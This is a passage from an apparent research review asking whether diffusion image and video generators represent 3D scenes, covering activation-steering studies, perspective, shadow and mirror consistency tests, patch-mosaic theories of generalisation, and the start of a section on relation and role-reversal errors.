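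In the best-known result, Bau and colleagues turned on the same 20 door units at different points in the church generator's pictures. Doors appeared on buildings, with a size, orientation and style that matched the wall, but not in the sky or on trees. *On the Units of GANs (Extended Abstract)* (2019) traced the signal through the later layers and found that it had a larger effect on buildings than near trees and sky.

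The units help produce doors, and the later layers combine the signal for a door with its surroundings, so the generator does more than paste in a fixed patch of pixels. This is weaker evidence that it represents a three-dimensional scene, because photographs of churches almost never show a door surrounded by sky, and a network could learn that from which textures appear side by side. The matching orientation is more interesting because it depends on which way the wall faces, but the generator could also produce it by lining the door up with the edges of nearby bricks and windows.

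### Early and late edits to the layout

Tinaz and colleagues tested how late in generation the layout of a diffusion model's picture can still be changed. They tried to confine ten kinds of object, including dogs, cars and bananas, to one quarter of the picture by adding the object's sparse-autoencoder features there and removing them elsewhere. A separate network then checked where the object appeared. Random placement would succeed 25% of the time.

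| Stage of denoising | Object in the chosen quarter |
|---|---|
| Early | 80% |
| Middle | 35% |
| Late | 23% |

The layout was easiest to read from the activations in the later stages, but by then editing it there had little or no effect on the image. At that point the latent already contains the layout, and the network can recompute it at every step. In one middle-stage edit, the researchers tried to move a large book to the top left, but the book stayed where it was and a teacup in that corner turned into a second book.

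The comparison is not entirely even, because the early edits were ten times as strong as the middle ones, and very strong edits are more likely to produce unnatural activations. Tinaz and colleagues think the early edits had to be this strong because information bypasses the edited layer through the U-Net's skip connections, which link its first half directly to its second. The run without a prompt, which they did not edit, may also have weakened the effect.

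Classifier-free guidance can also weaken an edit. If an edit adds δ to both the prediction with the prompt and the one without it, their difference stays the same, so the final prediction changes by only δ. If the edit affects only the prediction with the prompt, the change is (1 + ω)δ, or 8.5δ at the guidance strength of 7.5 that Tinaz and colleagues used. For this reason, *One-Step is Enough* recommends adding a feature in the run with the prompt and subtracting it in the run without. A researcher who made the same edit in both runs could easily conclude that a feature had no effect.

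### Turning the camera

Viewpoint is a better test than position, because turning the camera changes the whole picture in a way that depends on the shapes in the scene. In *Viewpoint Textual Inversion*, Burgess, Wang and Yeung-Levy (2023) looked for artificial words that would control the viewpoint. They left Stable Diffusion itself unchanged and trained a small network to convert a camera position into a word vector, which they added to the prompt.

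With six photographs of one object, the method could produce good views from between the training positions. Outside that range, the object looked right but its pose was wrong. Burgess and colleagues argue that six photographs are too few to teach three-dimensional control, so the small network must be using control that Stable Diffusion already had. That is plausible, but the failure outside the range also fits a simpler explanation, that Stable Diffusion is blending the views in the six photographs.

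Their second experiment is harder to explain that way. They trained one set of viewpoint words on 88 scenes, and the words partly worked for new objects, such as a brown teddy bear, though the backgrounds still resembled those of the training scenes and the poses were not always accurate. This is decent evidence that Stable Diffusion has learned something about how objects look from different sides. But the experiment changes the prompt, so it doesn't identify an internal description of the scene that the network uses.

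Ding directly tested the internal signal for viewing direction in PixArt-α. One block of the network writes the direction into a plane within the activations, and later blocks carry it forward. But the viewpoint did not turn when Ding held the signal at a new value or used gradients to push generation towards a new direction. His explanation is that the network reads the direction at the objects, so changing this signal is not enough.

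### Motion and light

Video generators show a similar mix of success and failure. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, trained probes on three of them and used the probes' weights to reverse the direction of a rolling ball. They chose starting noise that normally made the ball roll left, then pushed the activations towards "right" during the early, noisy part of generation. This made the ball roll right more often than asking for that in the prompt, which worked 30% of the time for one generator and less than 5% for the others. Pushing towards "left" never made the ball roll right.

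These are better controls than most image studies have, but left and right are again directions on the flat picture, especially because the training videos showed the ball from above. Kneifl and colleagues could also read speed and gravity from the activations, but could not steer such properties. They think they had too few videos to train probes detailed enough for steering.

A property may be easiest to read in one layer of a generator but easiest to change in another. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found that physical information in video generators was most readable in the middle layers, while disturbing earlier layers had the largest effect on the motion. This may be partly because a disturbance in an early layer has more layers in which to grow.

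Most work on light aims at editing tools. *PractiLight* (2025) reports that self-attention activations track lighting much more closely than those of other layers, starting very early in denoising, and uses them to relight pictures. *LGTM* (2026) controls the light by altering the starting noise. Such control doesn't establish that the generator represents one light for the whole scene. If it does, changing the direction of the light at one object should also turn the shadows of all the others.

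## Perspective, shadow and reflection errors in generated images

A related test needs only the finished image, not the model's activations. If a generator draws everything from one scene, under one light and through one camera, the lines in the image must be geometrically consistent, which anyone can check with a ruler.

### What a single scene requires

A level camera with a focal length of F pixels puts a point that is X metres to its right, Y metres below it and Z metres in front of it at

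x = F·X/Z,  y = F·Y/Z

where x counts pixels to the right of the centre and y counts pixels below the horizon. Take F = 1,000 and a camera 1.6 metres above a kitchen floor. A line between the tiles runs away from the camera, going one metre to the right for every two metres forward. The edge of a counter, 0.7 metres below the camera, runs parallel to it.

| Distance from the camera | Tile line (x, y) | Counter edge (x, y) |
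|---|---|---|
| 2 m | (−500, 800) | (0, 350) |
| 4 m | (0, 400) | (250, 175) |
| 20 m | (400, 80) | (450, 35) |
| 200 m | (490, 8) | (495, 3.5) |

Both lines approach (500, 0), their vanishing point. Its position depends only on the direction of the lines, so every edge in the room that is parallel to these two must point there. A level counter turned to another angle would have a different vanishing point, also on the horizon. If its edges met 40 pixels below the horizon, the counter would have to slope down 4 centimetres for every metre away from the camera.

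Farid's shadow test has a similar basis. A light, a point that casts a shadow and that point's shadow lie on one straight line in space, and this kind of camera shows straight lines as straight. Suppose two cubes, each a metre tall, stand on flat ground 4 and 10 metres from the camera, with the sun ahead and to the right.

| Cube | Top corner (x, y) | Shadow of that corner (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m away | (0, 150) | (−500, 800) |
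| 10 m away | (100, 60) | (0, 200) |

A line from either shadow through the corner that casts it leads to (500, −500), the sun's position in the picture. If a generator drew the second shadow 100 pixels farther left, the shadow would look just as natural, but its line would pass 280 pixels below the sun.

A third rule is that the lines joining points on an object to their reflections in a mirror must also share a vanishing point, because they are all perpendicular to the mirror and therefore parallel.

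Any two lines in a picture meet somewhere unless they are parallel, so each test needs at least three lines. The shadow test also assumes one dominant light, and the vanishing-point test assumes that the edges are parallel in the scene. Okumura, Shiohara and Yamasaki (2025) point out in *ControlVP* that a single picture cannot establish that edges are parallel. The assumption is safe for a tiled kitchen but less safe for an old street.

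### DALL·E 2's kitchens, mirrors and spheres

Besides the cubes that failed the shadow test, Farid examined DALL·E 2 images of 25 kitchens and 25 toy dinosaurs in front of a vanity mirror. In the kitchens, the lines between the floor tiles met at a single point to within a few pixels. The counter's lines met at a different point, which was not even on the floor's horizon. DALL·E 2 could evidently draw accurate perspective, but it did not apply the same perspective to the whole room.

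The reflections were much worse. In all but three of the dinosaur pictures, the reflection plainly did not belong to the scene, and two of those three failed the geometric test. Farid suggests that this is because mirrors are less common in the training data than floors and shadows.

He also measured shading, in *Lighting (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (2022). Under one distant light, the brightness of a matte surface is roughly

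I = L·N + A

where N is the direction the surface faces, L the direction and strength of the light, and A the light from all around. The visible half of a sphere faces many directions, so its shading reveals L. Farid used a fuller version of this formula with nine numbers, which can describe several lights at once.

He first compared 50 generated pictures of a concrete sphere in a garden with 50 photographs. The typical lighting in the two sets was similar, with a correlation (R²) of 0.80. He then compared the lighting on five spheres, pair by pair, in each of ten generated pictures. The correlations were only 0.54 to 0.69, although distant light should fall the same way on every sphere in a garden.

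The contrast between those figures is weaker evidence than it looks. The 0.80 comes from comparing medians over 50 pictures, which smooths out errors in the individual estimates, while the lower figures come from comparing single spheres. Farid did not measure photographs of several spheres in the same way, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement came from DALL·E 2 and how much from the method.

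### Classifiers that see only geometry

Sarkar and colleagues automated the search for geometric errors. They prompted Stable Diffusion XL, Kandinsky 3, DeepFloyd IF and PixArt-α with captions from 400,000 photographs of rooms and 125,000 of streets. Generated pictures can often be identified by their texture, so the researchers first trained an ordinary classifier on the pixels of real photographs and Kandinsky's pictures, and it was very good at telling them apart. They then used the pictures it got wrong or could not decide on as the hard test for three other classifiers.

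All three received geometric information extracted from the picture instead of its pixels. The first received a perspective field, which is another network's estimate of which way is up at each point and how far above or below the horizon that point lies. The second received the straight line segments, and the third received the outlines of objects and their shadows.

Their scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.97 across all the tests on Kandinsky's pictures. These scores are areas under the curve (AUC), the measure used in Zhan and colleagues' tests, so guessing would give 0.5. On the pictures where the pixel classifier did no better than chance, the line classifier scored 0.82 for rooms and the perspective-field classifier 0.84 for streets. To check that the classifiers weren't just recognising particular photo collections, Sarkar and colleagues also tested them on 1,000 recent photographs from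 other sources, and they still worked.

Sarkar and colleagues conclude that generators cannot reliably reproduce the geometry of real pictures. The scores show only that lines and shadows are distributed differently in generated pictures than in photographs. For example, a generator that tended to show rooms from a slightly higher viewpoint than photographs do would produce a recognizably different perspective field, even if every line were drawn correctly.

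The paper's supplement gives this worry some support. Camera angles differed between the real and generated pictures. Simple statistics, such as the number and average length of the lines or the number of shadows, distinguished the two sets with an AUC of 0.58 to 0.75, though no value of these statistics is geometrically impossible.

Sarkar and colleagues reply that their classifiers did better than the simple statistics, and that heat maps of what influenced the classifiers often highlight real mistakes, such as two chairs with shadows from different lights. Both points support their case, but a neural network can also detect patterns of composition that a count of lines would miss. The heat maps are selected examples, and the researchers themselves describe some of the highlighted mistakes as plausible but difficult to confirm.

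The classifiers' performance on other generators is also hard to interpret. Classifiers trained on Kandinsky's images could detect images from Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-α, DALL·E 3 and Adobe Firefly, but not from DeepFloyd. Classifiers trained on DeepFloyd's images detected DeepFloyd's images well but generalised poorly to the other generators. If all the generators broke the rules of projection in the same way, the classifiers should have generalised better. The generators could easily differ in how they compose images, but they could also differ in the kinds of geometric error they make.

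A better control would be to render correct rooms with computer graphics, using the same camera angles as the generated images and similar furniture. If the classifiers labeled these renderings as generated, they would be detecting composition.

### Vanishing points in newer generators

Another solution is to measure the lines directly. Okumura and colleagues had annotators mark where the vanishing point should be in generated pictures of buildings along straight roads. They then ran a vanishing-point detector on the pictures, and the table shows how often it found a point close to the annotated one.

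| Generator | Pictures | Within 3° | Within 5° | Within 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 250 | 61.0% | 76.5% | 90.8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 50 | 70.0% | 88.0% | 98.0% |
| PixArt-α | 50 | 76.0% | 92.0% | 94.0% |

These figures are hard to turn into an error rate for ordinary pictures. The researchers built the collection to study inconsistent vanishing points, which makes the generators look worse than they are. But when the detector found several vanishing points, only the closest one counted, so a picture could pass even if one building's edges converged on a different point. The table suggests that most of the pictures contain a roughly correct vanishing point, as DALL·E 2's kitchen floors did.

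### Shadows and mirrors in a fixed scene

The best recent evidence on shadows is more favourable to the generators. In *Where Did the Light Come From?*, Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026) removed one object's shadow from each of 458 photographs and had image generators put a shadow back. The prompt did not specify a direction, so the generators had to infer it from the rest of the photograph. Human judges rated the shadow's direction as correct in 85.9% of the pictures produced by FLUX.1-Kontext, an editing model.

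Morita and colleagues also compared four generators by having a vision-language model (a system that answers questions about pictures) classify each generated shadow as pointing left, right or down. By this measure, FLUX.1-Kontext was right 79.7% of the time, Nano Banana Pro 79.0%, GPT-Image-2 73.4% and OmniGen2 61.0%, compared with 33% for guessing. People who named the direction from the shadowless photograph were right 85.7% of the time. The generators may be closer to human accuracy than their measured scores, because the vision-language model misclassified some real shadows.

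This is good evidence that generators can use the light in a scene, but only roughly. In the example with two cubes, the near shadow runs along the ground at 39 degrees below the horizontal and the far one at 22 degrees. If a generator copied the near shadow's angle, the far shadow would be 17 degrees off. It would still count as "left", but it would break the rule that the lines meet at the sun. Morita and colleagues similarly concede that a coarse direction in the picture is not the same as the position of a light. Giroux and colleagues used grey balls to test the direction of the light more finely, and newer generators were not clearly better on that test.

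Mirrors are harder. In *Fill My Mirror*, Basson, Vainer and colleagues (2026) argue that a generator working from a prompt alone can pick an arrangement that makes the reflection easy. They therefore blanked out the mirrors in existing pictures and had generators fill them in. Turning a mirror by 5 degrees can completely change what it reflects, so knowing how mirrors usually look helps little. FLUX.1 Fill and Qwen-Image-Edit produced attractive reflections with the wrong geometry, and Qwen-Image-Edit sometimes left the mirror unchanged.

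Even models trained on mirrors can still get reflections wrong. In an example from *MirrorWorld* (2026), MirrorFusion, a system built to generate mirror reflections, filled a mirror with unrelated shelves and people, while a general video model showed two paintings in the mirror when there was only one on the wall.

### Broader benchmarks and their judges

Two broader benchmarks cover more generators but measure geometry less directly. *Beyond Words and Pixels* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2025) introduces PicWorld, which has 1,100 prompts that imply a consequence without stating it. In the category that includes shadows, reflections and refraction, 17 generators scored between 4.0 and 6.6 out of 10, and Seedream 4.0 scored highest. The category also covers static electricity, such as a comb attracting scraps of paper, so the scores don't measure only how well generators depict light.

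A bigger problem is that PicWorld relies on a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, to check each picture. Morita and colleagues tested the same model on pairs of pictures, one with the correct shadow and one with the object and its shadow mirrored. It chose the correct picture only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, but 93% of the time when the alternative had no shadow at all. So PicWorld can probably detect a missing shadow, but it is likely to overlook one that points the wrong way.

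Han and colleagues also suspect that the commercial generators lead partly because a language model first rewrites the prompt to describe explicitly what should happen. That would improve the pictures without improving how the image network represents scenes.

Wu and Huang (2026), in *Can Image Models Imagine Time?*, test whether image models keep a scene consistent while something happens in it. Their benchmark, ImageTime, has 750 prompts, each for a single image whose four panels show an event, such as milk being poured from a bottle into a glass. The people, objects, background and camera should persist across the panels, and the bottle should empty as the glass fills. GPT-5.5 scored the results out of 10.

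| Generator | ImageTime score |
|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 7.86 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 7.45 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 7.16 |
| FLUX.2 Pro | 6.10 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 5.41 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 5.32 |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 4.98 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 1.57 |

Stable Diffusion XL scored so badly mainly because it often failed to draw four panels in order. The better generators still let the background drift, made objects jump between panels and left the bottle full after pouring. Wu and Huang call the benchmark a behavioural probe, not direct evidence of an internal world model. Caution is warranted partly because the camera is supposed to stay still and the generator makes all four panels at once. Self-attention could therefore keep a kitchen constant by copying its appearance from panel to panel, with no record of its shape. Prompts that moved the camera between panels would be a better test of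 three-dimensional structure.

### Bad scenes and bad rendering

A wrong shadow can have the same two causes as in the faulty ray tracer. Either the scene is wrong, because the generator's internal description gives each cube its own sun, or the rendering is wrong, because the later layers draw some shadows incorrectly from a description with one sun. A probe for light direction could tell the two apart, because its readings should differ from cube to cube only if the scene is wrong.

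Pictures alone can also provide a clue, because each cube has several corners. If the lines from one cube's corners meet at one point, but its neighbour's lines meet at another, the generator has probably treated each cube as if it had its own light. If even the lines from a single cube fail to meet, the shadow may be little more than a familiar dark shape. Farid shows some shadows that have the wrong shape for their cube and others that are detached from it, and a separate light for each cube would not explain either error.

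Other studies supply the geometry and test whether the generator can draw it. Okumura and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 an extra network that follows building outlines drawn by a user. Redrawing the faulty parts of the pictures raised the share within 3 degrees of the right vanishing point from 61.0% to 73.1%. Basson and colleagues estimated the shape of each room, projected its visible parts into the mirror and used FLUX.1 Fill to complete the rest. On 50 real photographs, this reduced the error by roughly a fifth where the mirror reflects something visible.

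Both results suggest that much of the difficulty is working out where things go. But they don't rule out bad rendering as another cause, because each method also does some of the drawing. Okumura and colleagues trained their network on 50,000 views of London, and Basson and colleagues pasted correct pixels into the mirror.

Evidence from shadow repair points more towards bad rendering. When Morita and colleagues gave FLUX.1-Kontext photographs in which a shadow pointed the wrong way, it corrected 83.2% of them. The rest of the picture was evidently enough for it to infer roughly where the light was. If a generator could also correct the shadows in its own pictures, its mistakes would be hard to attribute to a lack of knowledge about how shadows fall. It would have failed to apply that knowledge while composing the picture. This could be tested on commercial systems using only prompts.

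### Human errors and coarse depth

Defenders of world models can also point out that people miss such errors and painters make them. Farid cites studies in which viewers were poor at noticing inconsistent shadows, reflections and lighting. A painter who gets a table's shadow wrong may still know exactly where the table is, just as the faulty ray tracer may have the correct geometry.

This reply works better for small errors than for large ones. In Morita and colleagues' tests, people preferred the correct shadow to the mirrored one 91% of the time. The comparison with painters also leaves out how generators learn. The basic training formula penalises a misplaced shadow whether or not a viewer would notice it. Human inattention can still affect generators through paintings in the training data, or through later training that rewards pictures people like. If the second route matters, training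 on preferences should remove the errors people notice and leave the ones they overlook. Researchers could check this by comparing the same generator before and after that training.

A different defence is that a generator may represent depth well enough to pass a depth probe but too coarsely to draw accurate perspective lines. The arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose a generator draws the far end of the counter edge from the first table at the height for a distance of 4.8 metres, when the true distance is 4 metres. This would pass El Banani and colleagues' depth test, which allows errors of up to a factor of 1.25. But the far end would be 29 pixels too high, and the edge would reach the horizon at x = 429 instead of x = 500. Measured as an angle from the camera, the error is 3.4 degrees, enough to fail Okumura and colleagues' strictest test.

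The floor lines in DALL·E 2's kitchens were accurate to within a few pixels, but the counter followed a different perspective. Coarse depth alone doesn't explain this well, because it should scatter errors around the right answer and make the floor lines much less accurate. If it were the whole explanation, generators whose activations give more precise depth should also draw straighter rooms. Precise parts that disagree with each other are closer to what one would expect if the generator mostly matches each piece of a picture to its surroundings.

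## Explaining images as mosaics of training patches

A denoising network that learned its training objective perfectly could only reproduce its training images. Real generators mostly make new pictures, so they must fall short of the objective in some useful way. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) works out what this shortfall would look like in a simple kind of network. It gives the most precise account of how a generator could match each piece of a picture to its surroundings. The paper's formula has no term for a scene, but it predicted the individual pictures the network made.

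### Why a perfect denoiser memorises

The training formula asks the network for the noise, which is equivalent to asking for the clean image. A given noisy picture could have come from any training image plus the right noise. The answer with the smallest average squared error is therefore an average of all the training images, weighted by how likely each is to be the source:

x̂₀ = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ,  wᵢ ∝ exp(−‖xₜ − xᵢ‖² / 2σₜ²)

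Here xᵢ is a training image, ‖xₜ − xᵢ‖² is its squared distance from the noisy picture, added up over all pixels, and the weights sum to one. Suppose there are only two training images, A and B, and the squared distance to A is 40 less than the squared distance to B. Then A's weight is exp(20/σₜ²) times B's. When the noise level σₜ is 20, this ratio is 1.05, so the estimate is a nearly even blend of A and B. The ratio rises to 148 at a noise level of 2 and to 485 million at a noise level of 1.

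Each denoising step moves the picture towards the weighted average. If the picture is already slightly closer to A, the step brings it closer still, which raises A's weight at the next step. The program has copied A by the end. Kamb and Ganguli conclude that any originality must come from the network's failure to learn this ideal denoiser.

*Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues, 2024) compared four networks, including U-Nets and transformers, with the ideal denoiser for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 photographs of animals and vehicles. The networks came close to the ideal at very low and very high noise. At intermediate noise levels they departed from it, and their errors were similar.

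### From whole images to patches

Kamb and Ganguli traced the failure to two properties of convolutional networks. One is locality, which means that each output pixel depends only on a window of the picture around it. The other is equivariance, which means that the network does the same calculation at every position, so shifting the input shifts the output. They derived the best possible denoiser with both properties:

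x̂₀(p) = Σ_q w_q · centre(q),  w_q ∝ exp(−‖window(p) − q‖² / 2σₜ²)

The sum now runs over patches q, taken from every position in every training image. For each pixel p, the denoiser compares the noisy window around p with all these patches and averages the colours of their central pixels, giving more weight to closer matches. Each pixel has its own weights, so opposite corners of the picture can come to resemble different training images.

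Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and windows of 3 × 3 pixels. If black is −1 and white is +1, the weight of white is exp(2S/σₜ²) times the weight of black, where S is the sum of the noisy pixel values the denoiser uses and σₜ is the noise level. The ideal denoiser sums the whole picture, so every pixel gets the same estimate and the result is one of the two training images. The local denoiser sums only the nine values in each pixel's window. At a noise level of 1, if a pixel's window sums to 1.5, white gets about 20 times the weight of black and the pixel's estimate is about 0.9. A pixel elsewhere whose window sums to −1.5 gets an estimate of about −0.9, so one region turns white while the other turns black.

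In the finished picture, every pixel has the majority colour of its own window. A black stripe on a white background must therefore be at least two pixels wide, because a one-pixel stripe fills only three of the nine places in the window, while a two-pixel stripe fills six. A picture 32 pixels wide has room for 16 two-pixel stripes, each either black or white, so two training images can produce at least 65,536 different pictures.

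Kamb and Ganguli call the result a locally consistent patch mosaic. They prove that each pixel ends up with the colour at the centre of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. In real networks, the window of surrounding pixels shrinks as denoising proceeds, so the pieces of the mosaic get smaller. Kamb and Ganguli fitted the window sizes to the trained networks, since the theory does not predict them.

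### Trousers with three legs

To test the theory, they trained small, attention-free networks on images of handwritten digits, clothing and faces, and on CIFAR-10. They then gave the formula and the network the same starting noise and compared the two pictures. Their measure, r², is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a prediction no better than the average pixel value, and negative for anything worse. For the best-matched network on each dataset, the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96.

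The formula even reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toes. Late in denoising, the windows are less than about five pixels wide in a 28-pixel-wide image, so a region turning into a trouser leg gets no information about how many legs are forming elsewhere. A third leg can form because each small patch of it looks like part of a normal pair of trousers, which is all the mosaic requires. This is strong evidence for the explanation in these networks, because the formula often put the extra leg in the same place as the network did when both started from the same noise.

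Kamb and Ganguli also tried the formula, unchanged, on a U-Net with self-attention that someone else had trained on CIFAR-10. The median r² fell to about 0.77, still above the ideal denoiser's 0.48. In the largest group of pictures, the network produced a recognisable object where the formula produced a less coherent patchwork with similar colours. The network often separated the object from its background and smoothed the background. Attention seems to contribute some of the coherence that the dispute is about.

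### Locality from the training data

Transformers have no built-in windows, but results from Niedoba and colleagues suggest that they also work locally. The researchers measured how much changing each input pixel of a U-Net affected each output pixel. Half of the total effect came from a 3 × 3 patch at very low noise, and from a 13 × 13 patch at high noise. They then built a denoiser from overlapping training patches. Its pictures resembled those of all the networks, including transformers, more closely than the ideal denoiser's pictures did (a similarity of 0.55 versus 0.34). However, the patch-based pictures had obvious flaws because small errors built up over the denoising steps.

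Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that locality comes from the pictures and not from the architecture. They start with the best denoiser that uses only weighted sums, known as the Wiener filter. It splits a picture into patterns in which pixels vary together across the training set, and multiplies each pattern by

λ² / (λ² + σₜ²)

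where λ² is the pattern's variance. With a noise variance of 1, a pattern with variance 4 keeps 80% of its strength, while one with variance 0.25 keeps 20%. In varied photographs, neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so the filter draws mostly on nearby pixels, and its reach shrinks as the noise falls. On CIFAR-10, the filter, a U-Net and a transformer all had similar maps of which input pixels mattered.

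Lukoianov and colleagues then added a faint letter W, in a random colour, to every CIFAR-10 image and trained a new U-Net on these images. Its map of influential pixels took on the shape of the W. In a network trained on centred faces, pixels near one eye depended on pixels around the other. So even a purely convolutional network can learn to use distant information if this reduces its error.

This removes one reason to think that generators cannot represent a whole scene, but it also gives sceptics a new way to explain why distant parts of an image agree. The eyes in a centred portrait may match because those two areas of the image vary together, which is a surface statistic.

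The evidence for locality also has a gap. Both teams averaged their maps over many pictures, and Lukoianov and colleagues acknowledge that treating the map as the same for every picture is a strong assumption. If a shadow depends on a lamp, the pixels that matter are wherever the lamp is. Averaging over pictures with lamps in different places would spread that dependence over so many pixels that the network would look local.

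### What a good fit measures

The high scores do not carry over to other networks. Lukoianov and colleagues also removed self-attention from their U-Net, but Kamb and Ganguli's formula reached an average r² of only 0.30 on CIFAR-10. In *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026) compared the formulas on the same networks. Their improved formula replaces the hard-edged patches with graded weights, which they tuned to match a trained network. The scores below are r² against pictures generated by a second network.

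| Source of the prediction | CIFAR-10 | Human faces | Animal faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another trained network | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Improved patch formula | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Wiener filter | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Kamb and Ganguli, patches from any position | 0.66 | not tested | not tested |
| Kamb and Ganguli, patches from the same position | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Ideal denoiser | −0.14 | 0.06 | −0.23 |

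The Wiener filter's score is the most informative, because the filter uses no patches, only correlations between pairs of pixels, but does about as well as the best patch formula. An r² of about 0.7 evidently requires little more than getting the broad areas of light and colour right. A score of 0.77 for a network with attention therefore doesn't mean that the mosaic theory explains three quarters of how the network composes a picture. The remaining gap may contain most of what makes the picture look like a particular object. Niedoba and colleagues observe that pictures from the patch formulas lacked global coherence, and that the datasets mostly show a single subject.

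The theory predicts the output of networks with attention more accurately when they have had little training. In *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026) trained U-Nets with attention and transformers on sets of 10,000 images. After 30 passes through the CIFAR-10 images, the patch formula predicted the transformer's pictures with a median r² of 0.906. After 400 passes, the median had fallen to 0.881, and on handwritten digits it fell from 0.899 to 0.812. Perhaps the networks learn local regularities first and longer-range ones later, but with so few images, they may also have started to memorise.

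There is less evidence about generators that follow instructions. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025), Bradley studied models that are given the locations of objects and were trained on computer renderings of simple solids. Some could draw more objects than they had seen together in training, and these were the models that worked locally. At high noise, the pixels around a location depended mainly on the instruction for that location, and at low noise they depended on nearby pixels. A model that had failed to draw the extra objects succeeded when Bradley forced it to work locally. Bradley found only preliminary signs of a similar structure in Stable Diffusion XL, which takes text prompts.

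This makes it harder to use generality as a criterion for a world model. Treating each cube separately could let a generator draw an unfamiliar number of cubes correctly, but it could also cause the generator to give them inconsistent shadows.

### From the theory to large generators

The sceptic argues that the patch theory predicts a generator's images without representing a scene, so the generator doesn't need to represent one either. There is good evidence that the theory fits small convolutional networks, at least the ones Kamb and Ganguli trained. It roughly fits networks with attention early in training, but fits them less well later.

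The theory contains no scene in the sense that nothing in its formula represents distance or the direction of light. However, the formula describes which picture a given noise input produces, and a network may compute that picture in another way. The network doesn't search through all the training patches, and it could use its own internal variables to get the same result.

A close fit does limit what those variables can do. If each pixel depends only on a small window, no record of a single sun can affect the whole picture within one step. Information can spread further only through the picture itself, over several steps. A window five pixels wide reaches two pixels to each side, so information can travel up to 40 pixels in 20 steps.

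The conclusion is the weakest part, because the test pictures barely involve a scene. A 28-pixel image of a shirt has no vanishing point and no second object whose shadow must be consistent with the first one's. Success on such pictures shows that a network can produce varied and plausible images without a scene model, but it is much weaker evidence about a network that draws furnished rooms from a prompt. Depth is also easiest to read from Stable Diffusion's self-attention layers, a type of layer the theory does not cover.

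Applying the patch formula and a depth probe to the same network could connect the two bodies of evidence. If the formula predicted the pictures almost perfectly, including the objects, and the probe still detected depth, the depth signal would probably be a by-product. If the formula failed mainly in pictures where the probe found a clear layout, it would be more likely that the network uses that layout.

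### Mosaics that follow a layout

The two explanations are also compatible. Suppose a generator settles a rough depth map, m, and then chooses patches that suit both their surroundings and the map:

w_q ∝ exp(−‖window(p) − q‖² / 2σₜ²) · P(q | m at p)

If the surroundings make a patch of gravel twice as likely as a patch of hazy hillside, but the map m marks the place as distant and multiplies the hillside's odds by 50, the hillside becomes 25 times as likely as the gravel. The result could still be a mosaic, with every pixel taken from the centre of some training patch, but the generator would have used a description of the scene to compose it, and changing m would move the hills. Calling the finished picture a mosaic therefore doesn't settle the dispute, which is about how the generator selects the pieces.

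Hunt and colleagues give a reason to take this possibility seriously. They show that a patch denoiser starts to copy when its window contains enough information to identify a single training image. Identifying one image among 10,000 takes the answers to about 13 yes-or-no questions. In their formula, the largest window that avoids copying grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of images, so going from 10,000 images to a billion would make it just 1.5 times as wide. A generator that only averaged patches would therefore have to keep its windows small, however much training data it had.

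But Hunt and colleagues' framework allows any restricted information about the noisy picture, and a window is only one example. Specifying which of 16 directions the light comes from takes four yes-or-no answers. A pixel could receive that along with a small window without getting close to the limit. The need to avoid memorisation therefore explains why a denoiser must ignore most of the picture, but not why it would ignore the direction of the light.

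### Predictions about distant parts of a picture

If an image is purely a mosaic of training patches, its parts should be less consistent with each other the farther apart they are. Suppose someone asks for two cubes on a pavement and varies the gap between them. The cubes' shadows should match best when both cubes fit within one window, and match less well as the gap grows. Details that the generator settles late, when the windows are small, should be the least consistent. But a generator that draws both shadows from a single stored representation of the light should do about equally well at any distance, provided the cubes stay the same size and are equally easy to draw.

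In Lukoianov and colleagues' account, distant parts of an image can agree if they vary together at fixed positions in the training pictures. This can explain matching eyes in centred portraits, but it is much harder to explain this way why a shadow fits a lamp when both could be anywhere in the picture. A generator with a scene model should get both right. To test between these explanations, researchers could train one generator on centred faces and another on the same faces at random positions and sizes, then compare how often the eyes match.

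DALL·E 2's kitchens, which have accurate floors but mismatched counters, are hard for both sides to explain. A model working through small windows could carry the angle of a line from one tile to the next, but errors should build up across the room. The floor's precision therefore suggests that something coordinated the whole floor, though that coordination did not extend to the counter.

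## Relations, attribute binding and role reversal

A scene depends on how its objects are related as well as which objects it contains. "A cat chasing a mouse" and "a mouse chasing a cat" name the same animals and the same action but describe different events. A generator with a model of the scene should track which animal is chasing, even in an arrangement it has rarely or never seen. If a generator instead treats the prompt as an unordered collection of words, it can include both animals and the action but can't tell which animal is chasing, so it will probably arrange them as they usually appear in pictures.

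An image can put objects in the right positions and still get the relation between them wrong. Malakouti and Kovashka (2025) point out in *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that a mouse chasing a cat must be behind the cat, face it, look at it and have the pose of a running animal. A role reversal occurs when the generator swaps the agent and the object of the action. The generator fails at attribute binding when it gives a property to the wrong object, such as drawing a blue cube and a red ball for "a red cube and a blue ball".

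Role reversals differ from wrong shadows because the picture can still be coherent. If a user asks for a mouse chasing a cat and gets a cat chasing a mouse, the only error is the mismatch with the prompt. Role reversals are therefore better evidence about how the prompt determines the scene than about whether the generator represents scenes at all. Some of these errors also begin in the text encoder, before the image network runs.

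### Early tests on DALL·E 2

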